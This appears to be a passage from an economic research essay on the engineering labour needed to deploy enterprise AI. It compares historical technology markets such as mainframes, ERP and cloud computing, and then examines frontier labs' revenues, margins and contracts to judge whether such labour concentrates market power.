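The money invested in these businesses can be far out of proportion to their staff. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each person costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. Microsoft's 6,000 experts would then cost $2.4 billion a year, so its $2.5 billion investment would last about a year. Either customers' fees will cover much of the cost, or the investment includes salaries Microsoft was already paying. If OpenAI's company had 500 engineers, its $4 billion would pay them for 20 years. Most of that money must therefore be for acquisitions and future growth.

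Ode's figures are easier to reconcile. Its engineers work in three-person teams at Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers. If all 160 engineers worked in teams of three, Ode could handle about 53 projects at once. By November it was working with several dozen companies, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary of a report by The Information.

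### From diagnosis to a working system

OpenAI typically starts an engagement by diagnosing where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers help choose a few processes, and the engineers then design, build, test and launch a system for each. They connect the model to the customer's data and existing software, and to the controls that limit what it may do.

Fractional AI's project for Airbyte, described by AI Engineer, shows what the building stage involves. Airbyte sells software that moves data between other companies' systems. Each data source needs a connector, and to make one, somebody has to read the source's technical documentation and enter settings such as its login method. Fractional AI built a tool that reads the documentation and drafts the settings, which a user then checks and edits.

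Its engineers had the language model fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text, so that Airbyte's software could use the answers directly. They measured accuracy by comparing the drafts with existing connectors. They also had to set permissions, make the tool work for many users and design its screens. Much of this was ordinary software engineering that would have been necessary even with a better model.

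Ode built an agent to help LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, set up new customers. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. According to Le Fil IA, setup used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or fewer. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars, owns the agent outright and is selling it to other companies.

If the fee was $3 million and an engineer-day cost $2,000, LogicGate paid for the equivalent of 1,500 days. Set-up time fell by at least 25%, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the fall could come from changes LogicGate made to its own process. Setting up a customer is also deployment labour for LogicGate's software, so one AI project may have reduced the labour needed to deploy a different product.

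Most of Ode's clients pay fixed fees, and fewer than 10% pay bonuses for results. For a bonus, both sides must agree on a measure, a starting point and a target. Ode negotiates these terms after signing the contract, once an exploratory phase has produced enough data. Its competitor Hyde ties almost half its contract revenue to results, such as a car seller meeting its sales targets. Hyde typically sends two engineers for about four weeks. That is roughly 40 engineer-days, about a quarter of what Amazon's teams supply in one engagement.

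### Job postings and integrators' programmes

Job openings are a poor guide to how many engineers are working on deployment. In May 2026 Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, classified by hand 229 of OpenAI's 703 openings (33%) and 105 of Anthropic's 390 (27%) as enterprise sales and support, a category that includes account executives and marketing staff as well as forward deployed engineers. The counts show that selling to organizations was a large part of both labs' hiring plans, but they don't measure how much of the new staff's time would go into deployment.

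Nazarova's count of 7,300 American postings uses a narrower job title but covers all employers. A posting can go unfilled or lead to several hires, and a company can give an existing consulting job the new title. CIO Dive reported that Google Cloud had advertised 59 engineering roles for an AI unit in its sales organization, a tiny number compared with its partners' staff.

Google says more than 330,000 people at integrators have trained to install its AI. Accenture is training 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude models, according to *Anthropic Commits $100M to Build a Claude Consulting Partner Network*. Channel Dive reported that Cognizant has given about 350,000 employees access to Claude. The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026) lists commitments of $400 million by PwC and $100 million by KPMG, along with 5,000 engineers at NTT DATA.

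These totals overstate the labour available for deployment. A Cognizant employee with access to Claude may use it only to write emails, and a consultant who has taken courses from both Google and Anthropic may appear in both companies' counts. But even if only 2% of the 330,000 people in Google's count worked full-time on AI projects, that would be 6,600 people, about 40 times Ode's staff.

In October Anthropic committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward deployed engineers at customers and partners by the end of 2027. The first groups come from integrators, consultancies, and customers such as the bank Morgan Stanley and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026). Millward's *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (2026) reported that the course lasts 12 weeks.

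Anthropic will spend an average of $10,000 per trainee. Twelve weeks of an engineer's time would cost about $92,000 at $400,000 a year. If employers keep paying their trainees, they will contribute about nine times as much as Anthropic, and none of their spending will appear in Anthropic's accounts.

### Ode's engineers and Anthropic's revenue

At the same assumed cost, Ode's 160 engineers would cost $64 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $65 billion in July, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026). The ratio is

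160 × $400,000 ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.1%.

Even if each engineer cost $1 million, the ratio would be only about 0.25%. This figure leaves out the engineers Anthropic employs directly to help customers. If there were 1,000 of them, each costing $400,000, the ratio would rise to about 0.7%. Palantir's comparable figure was 33% in early 2026, though that covers more than deployment labour.

By this measure Anthropic needs very little deployment labour. But Ode has only several dozen customers, so most of Anthropic's revenue must come from customers Ode has never worked with. The ratio for Ode's customers could be much higher. If a manufacturer pays Ode $3 million and spends $1 million on Claude in the first year, it spends $3 on deployment for each dollar of product, before counting its own staff's time.

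Total labour could also be large even though the labs supply little of it. Suppose $6.5 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue, comes from organizations that are rebuilding their processes around Claude. Suppose they also spend $1 on labour for each dollar spent on Claude, much less than the $4.40 or more that companies spent on labour per dollar of ERP software. The labour would then cost $6.5 billion a year, about 100 times as much as Ode's engineers.

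No published figures appear to settle whether these assumptions are too high or too low. Integrators rarely report AI deployment separately from their other work, and customers' accounts do not show how many hours nurses or loan officers spent explaining their jobs to engineers. The Next Web's article puts partners' earnings at up to $7.05 for every dollar customers spend on Google Cloud, but that figure covers cloud work in general. The research firm Omdia has estimated that AI services could bring integrators and other partners $267 billion in revenue by 2030, but a revenue forecast does not measure engineer-days.

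### Coding tools and redesigned hospitals

Anthropic could grow so quickly with few engineers partly because programmers adopt its coding tools on their own. Early in 2026 Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice as much as at the start of January, according to CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* (2026). Business subscriptions had quadrupled, and businesses provided more than half of the revenue. Willison argued that the labs began to make substantial revenue with coding agents and enterprise pricing.

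A programmer can install an AI coding tool in minutes and point it at code that is already stored as text. If the tool makes a mistake, running the program's tests may reveal it, and the programmer can restore the earlier version. Programmers can also usually connect the tool to other software themselves. A large employer still has to approve the tool's security and decide how to check its output, but it can start without redesigning anyone else's job.

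Anthropic's example of a harder case is a network of physician practices, where clinicians spend hours a day on notes, billing codes and prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. The engineers would start by meeting with clinicians and technical staff. The system would need the patient's record and the insurer's rules to draft an authorization request, and somebody would have to check the draft before sending it. The practices would also have to decide who is responsible if the draft leaves out a diagnosis, and what the staff who used to write the requests will do.

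A bank that automates loan applications faces similar questions, and regulators may also ask why it refused someone a loan. Engineers can build the software, but the bank's managers have to settle these questions, so the job is more like an ERP project than installing a coding tool.

The average amount of labour needed per dollar of AI depends on the mix of these uses. Suppose coding tools need 5 cents of labour per dollar of AI and redesigned processes need $3. If coding tools make up 80% of AI spending, the average is 64 cents. If redesigned processes later grow to half of spending and their labour falls to $2, the average rises to about $1.03, even though neither use has become harder. Rising deployment labour could therefore mean that AI is spreading into more difficult work.

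### Why the labs supply engineers

The labs mostly say they employ deployment engineers because the skills are scarce. Anthropic says people who can make AI work inside a business are the hardest talent to find. Its training programme supports this account, because a company that wanted to keep deployment work for itself would have little reason to train 10,000 people at other firms. Amazon's plan for customers to take over their systems and Google's fund for integrators also support it. If the shortage is temporary, the vendors' share of deployment labour should fall once people at other firms are trained. But some vendors expect to stay. Ode promises to support customers over the long term, and Microsoft plans to keep improving its customers' systems.

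Engineers on site may also be looking for products to sell to other customers. OpenAI expects its deployment company to find the solutions that work best and bring them to more organizations, much as Palantir did. Anthropic's own engineers try to keep ownership of the software they build and license it to the customer, a condition that some companies have refused, according to Le Fil IA. Ode lets clients own their software and even resell it. Ode's engineers can still tell Anthropic what worked, but they cannot simply sell LogicGate's agent to LogicGate's competitors.

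Some customers may see this kind of learning as a threat. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has warned that the labs are collecting companies' data and will eventually compete with them. Karp sells an alternative, so the warning is partly advertising. Microsoft, which also competes with the labs for this work, promises not to use customers' data to train models in ways that would help those customers' rivals.

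It is harder to tell whether the companies are trying to lock customers in. Parekh thinks the labs want companies to build their models into everyday work for the long term. OpenAI's engineers design systems around capabilities that its future models will have, which could make those systems less suitable for another company's models. Microsoft argues that customers should be free to choose among models, but a system built on its platform may still be hard to move. The knowledge graph that Amazon leaves in a customer's AWS account may also be hard to move. Ode's clients own their code, which should make leaving easier, but they would have to adapt and retest it if they replaced Claude.

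Axios suggested a related motive, which is that labs find it harder to win customers on performance alone as the leading models become more alike. That could lead a lab to seek lock-in, but it also fits the view that vendors turn to services when their products are becoming commodities. The labs' engineering teams would look the same in both cases, so model prices and how often customers switch models would be better evidence.

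The private-equity investors have their own reason to pay for engineers, because the work can raise the value of companies they own. Suppose a $3 million project raises the yearly profit of a company that Blackstone owns by $1 million. If Blackstone later sells the company for ten times its yearly profit, it receives $10 million more. The project would be worthwhile for Blackstone even if Ode only broke even, and Anthropic would gain a paying user of Claude. Chamberlain, which Blackstone owns, forecasts that a home-security business Ode is helping to build will bring in $500 million a year by 2030. Its forecast before the venture was at most $160 million.

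These owners also help the labs reach customers. About half of Ode's clients belong to its investors, including at least six Blackstone companies, and the investors and consultancies behind OpenAI's venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. An owner can encourage a company's managers to try the service, which saves much of the usual sales effort. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic set up separate companies with private-equity partners, but not why Amazon, Microsoft and Google expanded their own deployment work without such partners within the same few months.

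## Where the cases agree and differ on market concentration

It will take years to learn whether the AI companies' engineers help to concentrate their market. The older markets are old enough for a rough test of the four rival predictions about heavy vendor labour: that it leads to concentration, that it is an early sign of commoditization, that it marks only an early stage of diffusion, and that it is uninformative by itself.

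### Coding the cases

The table uses the same definitions for every case. The year in each heading is roughly when customers began buying the technology in the form studied, and "late" means about twenty years after that, or the latest evidence if the technology is younger. Labour is heavy if a serious installation typically took months of skilled work, and light if a customer could start within days without help. Customers' own staff did a large part of the work in every case, so the table lists the outsiders who did most of the rest. A product market is highly concentrated if three sellers made more than half the sales. A services market is open if customers could choose among many firms.

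An asterisk marks an entry that rests on a published figure, sometimes from a nearby year. All the other entries are judgements.

| | Factory electrification (1883) | IBM mainframes (early 1950s) | Client/server (1989) | ERP (1992) | Cloud (2006) | Palantir (2008) | AI deployment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, early | Moderate | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy* | Light | Heavy | Light for coding tools, heavy for redesigned work |
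| Labour, late | Heavier | Still heavy | Unclear | Heavy | Heavier | Lighter per dollar of sales* | Unknown |
| Main outside suppliers | Equipment makers, utilities and consultants | IBM until 1970 | Integrators | Integrators* | Almost nobody, then partners | Palantir | Labs, cloud providers and integrators |
| Who kept the knowledge | Engineers generally | IBM and customers | Customers and integrators | Integrators and customers | Customers' programmers | Palantir | Unknown |
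| Scale economies | Strong in turbines and supply, weak in motors | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Unknown |
| Interfaces | Fairly open | Closed, later copied | More open | Closed | Partly open | Partly open | Unknown |
| Legal intervention | State regulation, 1935 Act | 1956 decree, 1969 suit | Microsoft antitrust case | Failed suit, 2004 | EU and UK measures | None identified | Unknown |
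| Product concentration after 10 years | High in heavy equipment, unclear in motors | High* | High in desktop operating systems, unclear in servers | High among large customers* | High | Low* | Unknown |
| Product concentration after 20 years | High in heavy equipment, lower in motors | High* | High in desktop operating systems*, unclear in servers | High* | High* | Not yet reached | Unknown |
| Services market after 10 years | Open | Mostly bundled with machines | Open | Open | Open | No separate market | Unknown |
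| Services market after 20 years | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Not yet reached | Unknown |

Even the entries with asterisks depend on definitions. SAP's high share after about ten years covers only large companies, and its share today is small under the broadest definition of ERP. Palantir is a company, not a technology, so its column records one seller's share of a very broad market.

Technologies are also at different stages after the same number of years. Cloud computing ran more than a third of all workloads after nineteen years. Twenty years after the first factory motor, electricity still drove well under a quarter of factory machinery, and most utilities had not yet become regulated local monopolies.

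### Both outcomes with heavy and with light labour

Mainframes and ERP software both took a lot of labour to deploy, and a few sellers dominated both product markets. Palantir's software also took a lot of labour to deploy, but after about ten years the company had less than 1% of the spending it hoped to win. Makers of small electric motors also had to fit their products into each customer's factory, yet many competed. A factory owner could buy the next motor from another company, whereas a mainframe customer usually had to rewrite its programs before changing manufacturers.

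Both outcomes also occurred where deployment took little labour. The cloud market concentrated around providers whose first customers used self-service. In *Staying Power*, a presentation based on his book about technology strategy, Cusumano (2012) puts Microsoft Windows at 95% of the desktop operating system market. He also describes how VHS took the entire consumer market for video recorders while Sony's rival format, Betamax, fell from 100% to nothing. However, many manufacturers made VHS machines, so no single company got all the sales.

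Cusumano explains these results by three conditions. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, must be strong. Competing products must differ little, and using several at once must be expensive or difficult. Video game consoles also need almost no installation, but they have had no permanent winner, because they differ from one another and keen players can afford to own more than one. None of the three conditions involves deployment labour, though Cusumano was explaining outcomes he already knew, which is easier than predicting them.

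Bresnahan offers a reason why products that need little deployment labour may often be sold in highly concentrated markets. A customer's cost of adjusting to a new system can give the current seller "account control", a phrase associated with IBM. Network effects can give a seller "control of standards", as they did for Microsoft. Deployment labour contributes mainly to account control. Bresnahan expects network effects to influence adoption most where individuals can use a product without reorganizing their work. Such products also need little deployment labour, so a dominant seller can defend its position in ways that don't depend on that labour. Microsoft, for example, tried to stop the spread of other companies' popular networking software, which worked with Windows.

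Scale economies match the pattern of concentration in the product markets better than deployment labour does. They were strong in turbines, mainframes, ERP software and cloud computing, all of which concentrated, and weak in small motors, which stayed more open. Scale economies are not enough to produce concentration on their own, since Palantir can also copy its software at almost no cost. Hindsight also explains part of the pattern, because scale economies are easier to notice in a market that a few companies already dominate.

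### The vendor's share and falling labour per customer

The vendor's share of deployment labour predicts market concentration no better than the total amount of labour does. IBM led the early mainframe market and supplied most of the outside help. SAP led the ERP market although integrators did most of the installation, and AWS led the cloud market although it did almost none of the deployment work for its first customers. Palantir did most of its own deployment but has a small market share.

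Outcomes differed within IBM's own history. The company kept its lead in mainframes after it began to charge separately for its engineers. But its long experience working in customers' offices did not protect its profits from client/server computing or win it a large share of the cloud market. These later failures count against the concentration prediction.

Falling labour per customer seems more closely related to a vendor's profit than to its market share. Palantir's margins improved greatly as it spent less on customers per dollar of revenue, but it still has only a small share of its potential market. ERP projects probably became cheaper in the late 1990s, but SAP already led by then. Labour per customer seems to have risen later on in both cloud computing and electrification, yet the leading cloud providers and the makers of heavy electrical equipment kept their dominance. Only Palantir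 has detailed figures, so its link between falling labour and profit may not be typical.

### The market for the labour itself

The cases agree most about the market for deployment services, which usually stayed open to new firms even when the product market did not. Many firms sold engineering to factories, installed SAP's software and moved companies to the cloud. These firms need trained people more than expensive equipment, so a group of experienced employees can leave to start a competitor.

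The two main exceptions were the electricity holding companies and IBM before 1970. In both cases, a company with power over the customer tied the labour to something else, and legal pressure helped end the arrangement. Without that pressure, these service markets might have stayed closed longer.

### Commoditization, early stages and the absence of a pattern

Small motors best support the prediction that heavy vendor labour is an early sign of commoditization. Salesmen first gave customers engineering help, and many makers later sold standard products. ERP software and mainframes are evidence against the prediction, since SAP and IBM stayed profitable while other firms did much of the deployment work.

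The early-stage prediction fits vendors' labour better than total labour. IBM and Palantir did less work for each customer, or for each dollar of revenue, as their products matured. But AWS added consultants and migration funding as it grew, because established companies were harder to move than programmers at small firms. Total labour often did not fall. Factories needed more engineering when they rebuilt around individual motors, and SAP's customers have to repeat much of an old project to adopt S/4HANA.

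The remaining view is that vendor labour is uninformative by itself. This fits the cases, but the data are too vague to test it well. If nobody knows the engineer-days per customer in most of these markets, we could easily miss a real relationship. A larger sample of firms with comparable accounts is therefore useful, even if it answers a slightly different question.

### Services and profit in nearly 400 software firms

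Suarez, Cusumano and Kahl (2013), in *Services and the Business Models of Product Firms*, studied publicly listed American companies that sold packaged software between 1990 and 2006. They left out games companies, which had almost no services revenue. They had usable data for 359 to 399 firms, depending on the test. They also searched microfilm for records of companies that had disappeared from the electronic database, such as Lotus, which IBM bought in 1995, so their sample is less dependent on survivors than a collection of famous cases.

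Services grew from about 30% of the average firm's revenue in 1990 to about 52% in 2006. The researchers counted maintenance contracts as services, along with consulting, installation, customization, training and technical support. Maintenance made up 55% to 60% of services revenue at firms that reported it separately. If the same proportion applied to all firms, other services made up only 21% to 23% of revenue in 2006, and not all of that was deployment labour.

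The study related each firm's operating margin (operating profit divided by sales) to the share of its revenue that came from services. Because profit can also affect how many services a firm offers, the researchers used a statistical method based on firms' earlier figures to separate the two effects. In some versions, they added the size or sales of all the other firms. They accounted for each firm's size, growth, market share and previous margin, and for the maturity of its part of the industry.

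If s is the services share, the part of the margin associated with services in one of the main estimates is

−0.717s + 0.640s².

This is lowest when s = 0.717 ÷ (2 × 0.640), or about 56%. The margin falls as the services share grows to that point, then rises. In the paper's illustration, raising services from 10% to 20% of revenue lowers the margin by 4.4 percentage points, while raising them from 80% to 90% increases it by 2.8 points. Even with this upturn, the formula gives a firm that sells only services a margin about 8 points lower than that of an otherwise similar firm that sells none.

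The turning point is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 74%. The estimate used 836 statistical instruments for 366 firms, and so many instruments can distort the result and weaken the usual checks. With only 385 instruments, the squared term that produces the upturn was no longer statistically significant. Services also had no significant effect on return on assets or return on equity.

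Suarez and colleagues think that once services are a large part of the business, firms get better at them and spread fixed costs over more work. Selection could produce a similar curve, because a firm that loses money on services has good reason to stop before they reach 80% of its revenue. The data suggest that many product companies subsidize services. One version of the analysis put expected margins at 41% on product sales and −36% on services for firms below the turning point, and at 22% and 37% for firms above it.

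These losses fit the idea that vendors use services to sell products. The paper cites earlier research on how mainframe makers first sold services to reluctant customers and then sold them computers. The maturity of a firm's product category had no significant effect on its margin, which gives little support to the view that services help profits only once an industry has matured.

The study provides much less evidence about market concentration. The correlation between a firm's services share and its market share in the same year was −0.10, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. A direct test would compare how much deployment labour each firm supplied when its market was young with its market share ten or fifteen years later. It would also need to separate installation from maintenance.

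### Different services at different stages

Cusumano, Kahl and Suarez (2015), in *Services, industry evolution, and the competitive strategies of product firms*, argue that the kind of service matters as well as the amount. They distinguish three kinds:

- Smoothing services make the existing product easier to buy or use. Examples include financing, standard installation, repairs and basic training.
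- Adapting services change what the product can do for a particular customer, for instance by adding features or connecting it to other systems.
- Substitution services let the customer pay for using the product without buying it, as with a leased car or software that runs on the seller's computers.

Deployment labour includes smoothing and adapting services. A consultant who shows clerks how to enter an order in R/3 is smoothing, while a programmer who writes a missing function is adapting. Renting a server from AWS is a substitution service, which removes the labour of installing a machine. IBM's early mainframe rentals combined all three, which is one reason we can learn so little from its accounts about the work its engineers did.

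Gomes, Lehman and colleagues (2021), in *A history-based framework of servitization and deservitization*, adopt the 2015 paper's account of how industries change. In the "ferment" phase, sellers try competing designs and customers do not yet understand the product, so training or consulting may persuade them to buy. In the "transition" phase, designs become more standard and competition shifts towards cost. In the "mature" phase, customers keep products for longer and tend to want maintenance and repairs. Services can therefore be important both early and late in an industry's life, but a vendor that writes custom software for new customers is in a very different position from one that collects maintenance fees from long-standing customers.

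Cusumano and colleagues also proposed ways that services affect industry structure, but their paper is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects.

*Antecedents of Servitization* (Visnjic, Arts and Ringov) tests a related idea using 5,320 yearly observations of 410 public companies between 1990 and 2011. It separates product-oriented services, such as installation and maintenance, from customer-oriented ones, such as consulting and financing. Its statistical model compares each company with itself in different years, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain the results.

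Companies were more likely to offer product-oriented services, such as installation, early in an industry's life and when competition or research spending was high. They were more likely to offer customer-oriented services in mature industries. Esade, the business school where two of the researchers worked, reports the same findings in its summary of the version published in 2019. The study measured competition as one minus the Herfindahl index, with market shares expressed as fractions, so product-oriented services were more common when the vendor's product market was less concentrated.

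This gives some support to the early-stage prediction and fits the view that vendors turn to services when competition is strong. It does not show whether those services later made the markets more concentrated. The data recorded only whether a company reported any revenue from each type of service, so a vendor with five engineers would look the same as one with 5,000, and a vendor that gave the work away might not appear to offer it.

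Visnjic and colleagues argue that companies in young industries offer these services partly to learn how customers use the product. Palantir and IBM did learn this way. But an integrator that does the work gains much of the same knowledge, as integrators of SAP's software did. Vendors' motives alone therefore do not show who will benefit from what the engineers learn.

### Why a few famous cases are weak evidence

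Cusumano warned that research on successful companies often relies on small samples and suffers from survivor bias. The cases here have the same weakness, since Palantir, SAP and AWS are well documented largely because they succeeded.

The six historical cases also overlap, so they provide less information than six unrelated markets would. IBM appears in the histories of mainframes, client/server computing and the cloud, and Microsoft sold desktop operating systems, ERP software and cloud services. IBM's decisions in the 1990s affected both how customers moved to servers and how many consultants it had when cloud computing began.

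Some causes can increase both deployment labour and market concentration. A bank with thousands of connected programs needs more help to install a new system and would also find it harder to switch to another. If many banks buy from the same vendor, its engineers may seem to have locked them in, even though the complexity of the banks' own systems explains both the need for engineers and the difficulty of switching. Concentration can also increase labour, since a company that already has a large market share can spread the cost of specialist engineers over more customers.

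Chance is another problem. Suppose three of six markets become concentrated, and some feature that has nothing to do with concentration is present in three of them. There are 20 ways to choose three markets from six. One choice matches the concentrated markets exactly and another is the exact opposite, so the feature has a 10% chance of looking like a perfect predictor in one direction or the other. The table has seven rows of possible causes. If they were all irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would look perfect is

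1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

### How far the cases should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that a new technology's product market will become concentrated, then learns that vendors are supplying most of the early outside labour. Four cases have clear entries for both market concentration and who supplied most of that labour. Three of the markets became concentrated, and vendors supplied most of the labour in mainframes but not in ERP or cloud computing. Vendors also supplied most of it in the Palantir case, the only one with low concentration.

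Taken literally, vendor labour is three times as common where concentration is low, which would reduce the forecast to 25%. That is far too large a change to base on one company. A standard correction for small samples adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with vendor labour and one without. The proportions with vendor labour then become two out of five among concentrated markets and two out of three among the others. The new probability is

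0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.67) ≈ 38%.

The answer depends heavily on the definition of concentration. If three sellers had to hold two-thirds of a market, instead of half, for it to count as concentrated, ERP and cloud computing would no longer qualify on the latest figures. Vendor labour would then be present in the only concentrated market and in one of the other three, and the forecast, calculated the same way, would rise to about 63%.

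The cases share companies and causes, so each could reasonably count as only half a case. The two answers then become about 42% and 58%, so a forecaster who starts at 50% should stay close to 50%.

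## What the evidence implies for frontier labs' market power

Evidence from older markets barely changes a forecast of frontier labs' market power, so an estimate has to rest mainly on the labs' own prices, accounts and contracts. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few of them would be economically dominant if, for years, they took most of what customers spend on models, kept a healthy margin after paying for computing, and captured a large part of the value that customers gain.

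### Sales, margins and customers' gains

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned about 63% of the two labs' combined revenue.

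That comparison favors Anthropic, which counts sales through partners in full. A report in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but Axios later explained that this figure used Anthropic's method (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). If the same method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, Anthropic's share of the total would fall to 55%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

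Both percentages leave out Google and include consumers' subscriptions, so neither is a market share. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey is a year old. Still, the three shares add up to 88%, so that total would have to be far too high for the labs to hold less than half of this market.

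Anthropic's margin depends on which computing costs one subtracts. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That leaves about 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But most of Anthropic's computing goes into research and training. All computing and infrastructure together cost $8.95 billion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, which leaves 45%. (Kahn puts computing for research alone at $9.7 billion, but that is hard to square with the quarterly figures.)

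The lower margin is the better measure of market power, because Anthropic would lose its customers if it stopped training new models. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*).

This margin has improved very quickly. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its margin fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth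 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. On its own adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the same quarter, more than its revenue. SAP, by contrast, had a pre-tax profit margin of 23% when it led the market for ERP software.

The labs' share of customers' gains is the hardest of the three to measure. Let V be what a system is worth to the customer, P the price the customer pays the lab, C the lab's computing cost and D the cost of deployment labour. The lab's share of the net gain is then

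(P − C) ÷ (V − C − D).

Suppose a bank pays a lab $1 million for a model that brings the bank $5 million of benefit, and the lab spends $500,000 on computing. With no deployment labour, their combined net gain is $4.5 million, and the lab's $500,000 profit is 11% of it. If deployment labour costs the bank $3 million, the net gain falls to $1.5 million and the lab's share rises to 33%, although its profit is unchanged. A lab can therefore capture a large share of the net gain when a project has disappointing results.

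No published accounts show V for organizations. Fried's *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A company that spends 0.1% of its budget on Claude and saves 1% elsewhere pays Anthropic at most a tenth of what it saves. Many companies may be saving less. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

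*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) gives a better estimate for consumers. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They put the benefit to American users at $97 billion in 2024, beyond anything those users paid, and compared it with about $7 billion of revenue at the leading providers. On those figures, the providers received around 7% of the two combined. The survey predates most business use of AI agents, and people often can't say accurately what a free service is worth to them.

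### What Anthropic's customers have promised to buy

The best evidence on contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay based on usage. Kahn reported that many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

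Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering companies lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that set a minimum spend. By June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is only about eight weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

By early November, Anthropic itself had made far larger commitments, totalling about $895.4 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the first version of the prospectus, whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of the rest is flexible, since either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

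A lab with such large fixed costs has good reason to fear a price war. Charging 8.4% less in the second quarter would have eliminated Anthropic's operating profit if customers had used no more. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so it grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter instead of $6 billion. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's newly published margins in mind.

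Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. A customer that large can afford to build its systems for several models and bargain with the labs that supply them. Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and losing a typical one would hardly affect its revenue.

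Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but, as with Palantir, rising spending is weak evidence of lock-in. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though some observers attribute it to seasonal effects. If he is right, customers can redirect at least their new spending within months.

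Long contracts could lock in customers even without deployment engineers, as minimum-spending agreements can in cloud computing. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist such contracts, but Britain's competition authority did not find that the cloud agreements harmed competition.

### Economies of scale against a short lead

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the main economic argument for expecting few sellers. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so average cost falls as sales grow. The same model can also serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading labs but thought these economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later. They were particularly concerned that the market could tip towards one seller,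 and that companies could use control of computing or popular applications to favour their own models.

Anthropic's accounts show how strong the scale effect could be. If the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers in the first half was mostly computing, about $6.5 billion of its computing spending went to research and other purposes. That is 40 cents per dollar of revenue, on top of 15 cents for serving customers. A rival with the same research programme and half the revenue would spend 80 cents per dollar on research and 15 on serving customers, leaving 5 cents for staff and everything else.

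The calculation assumes that a rival must do all the same research, but some don't have to. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, or rent it from competing hosts. Raschka's estimates rely on benchmark scores, which may not show how reliably a model handles a bank's loan files. The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

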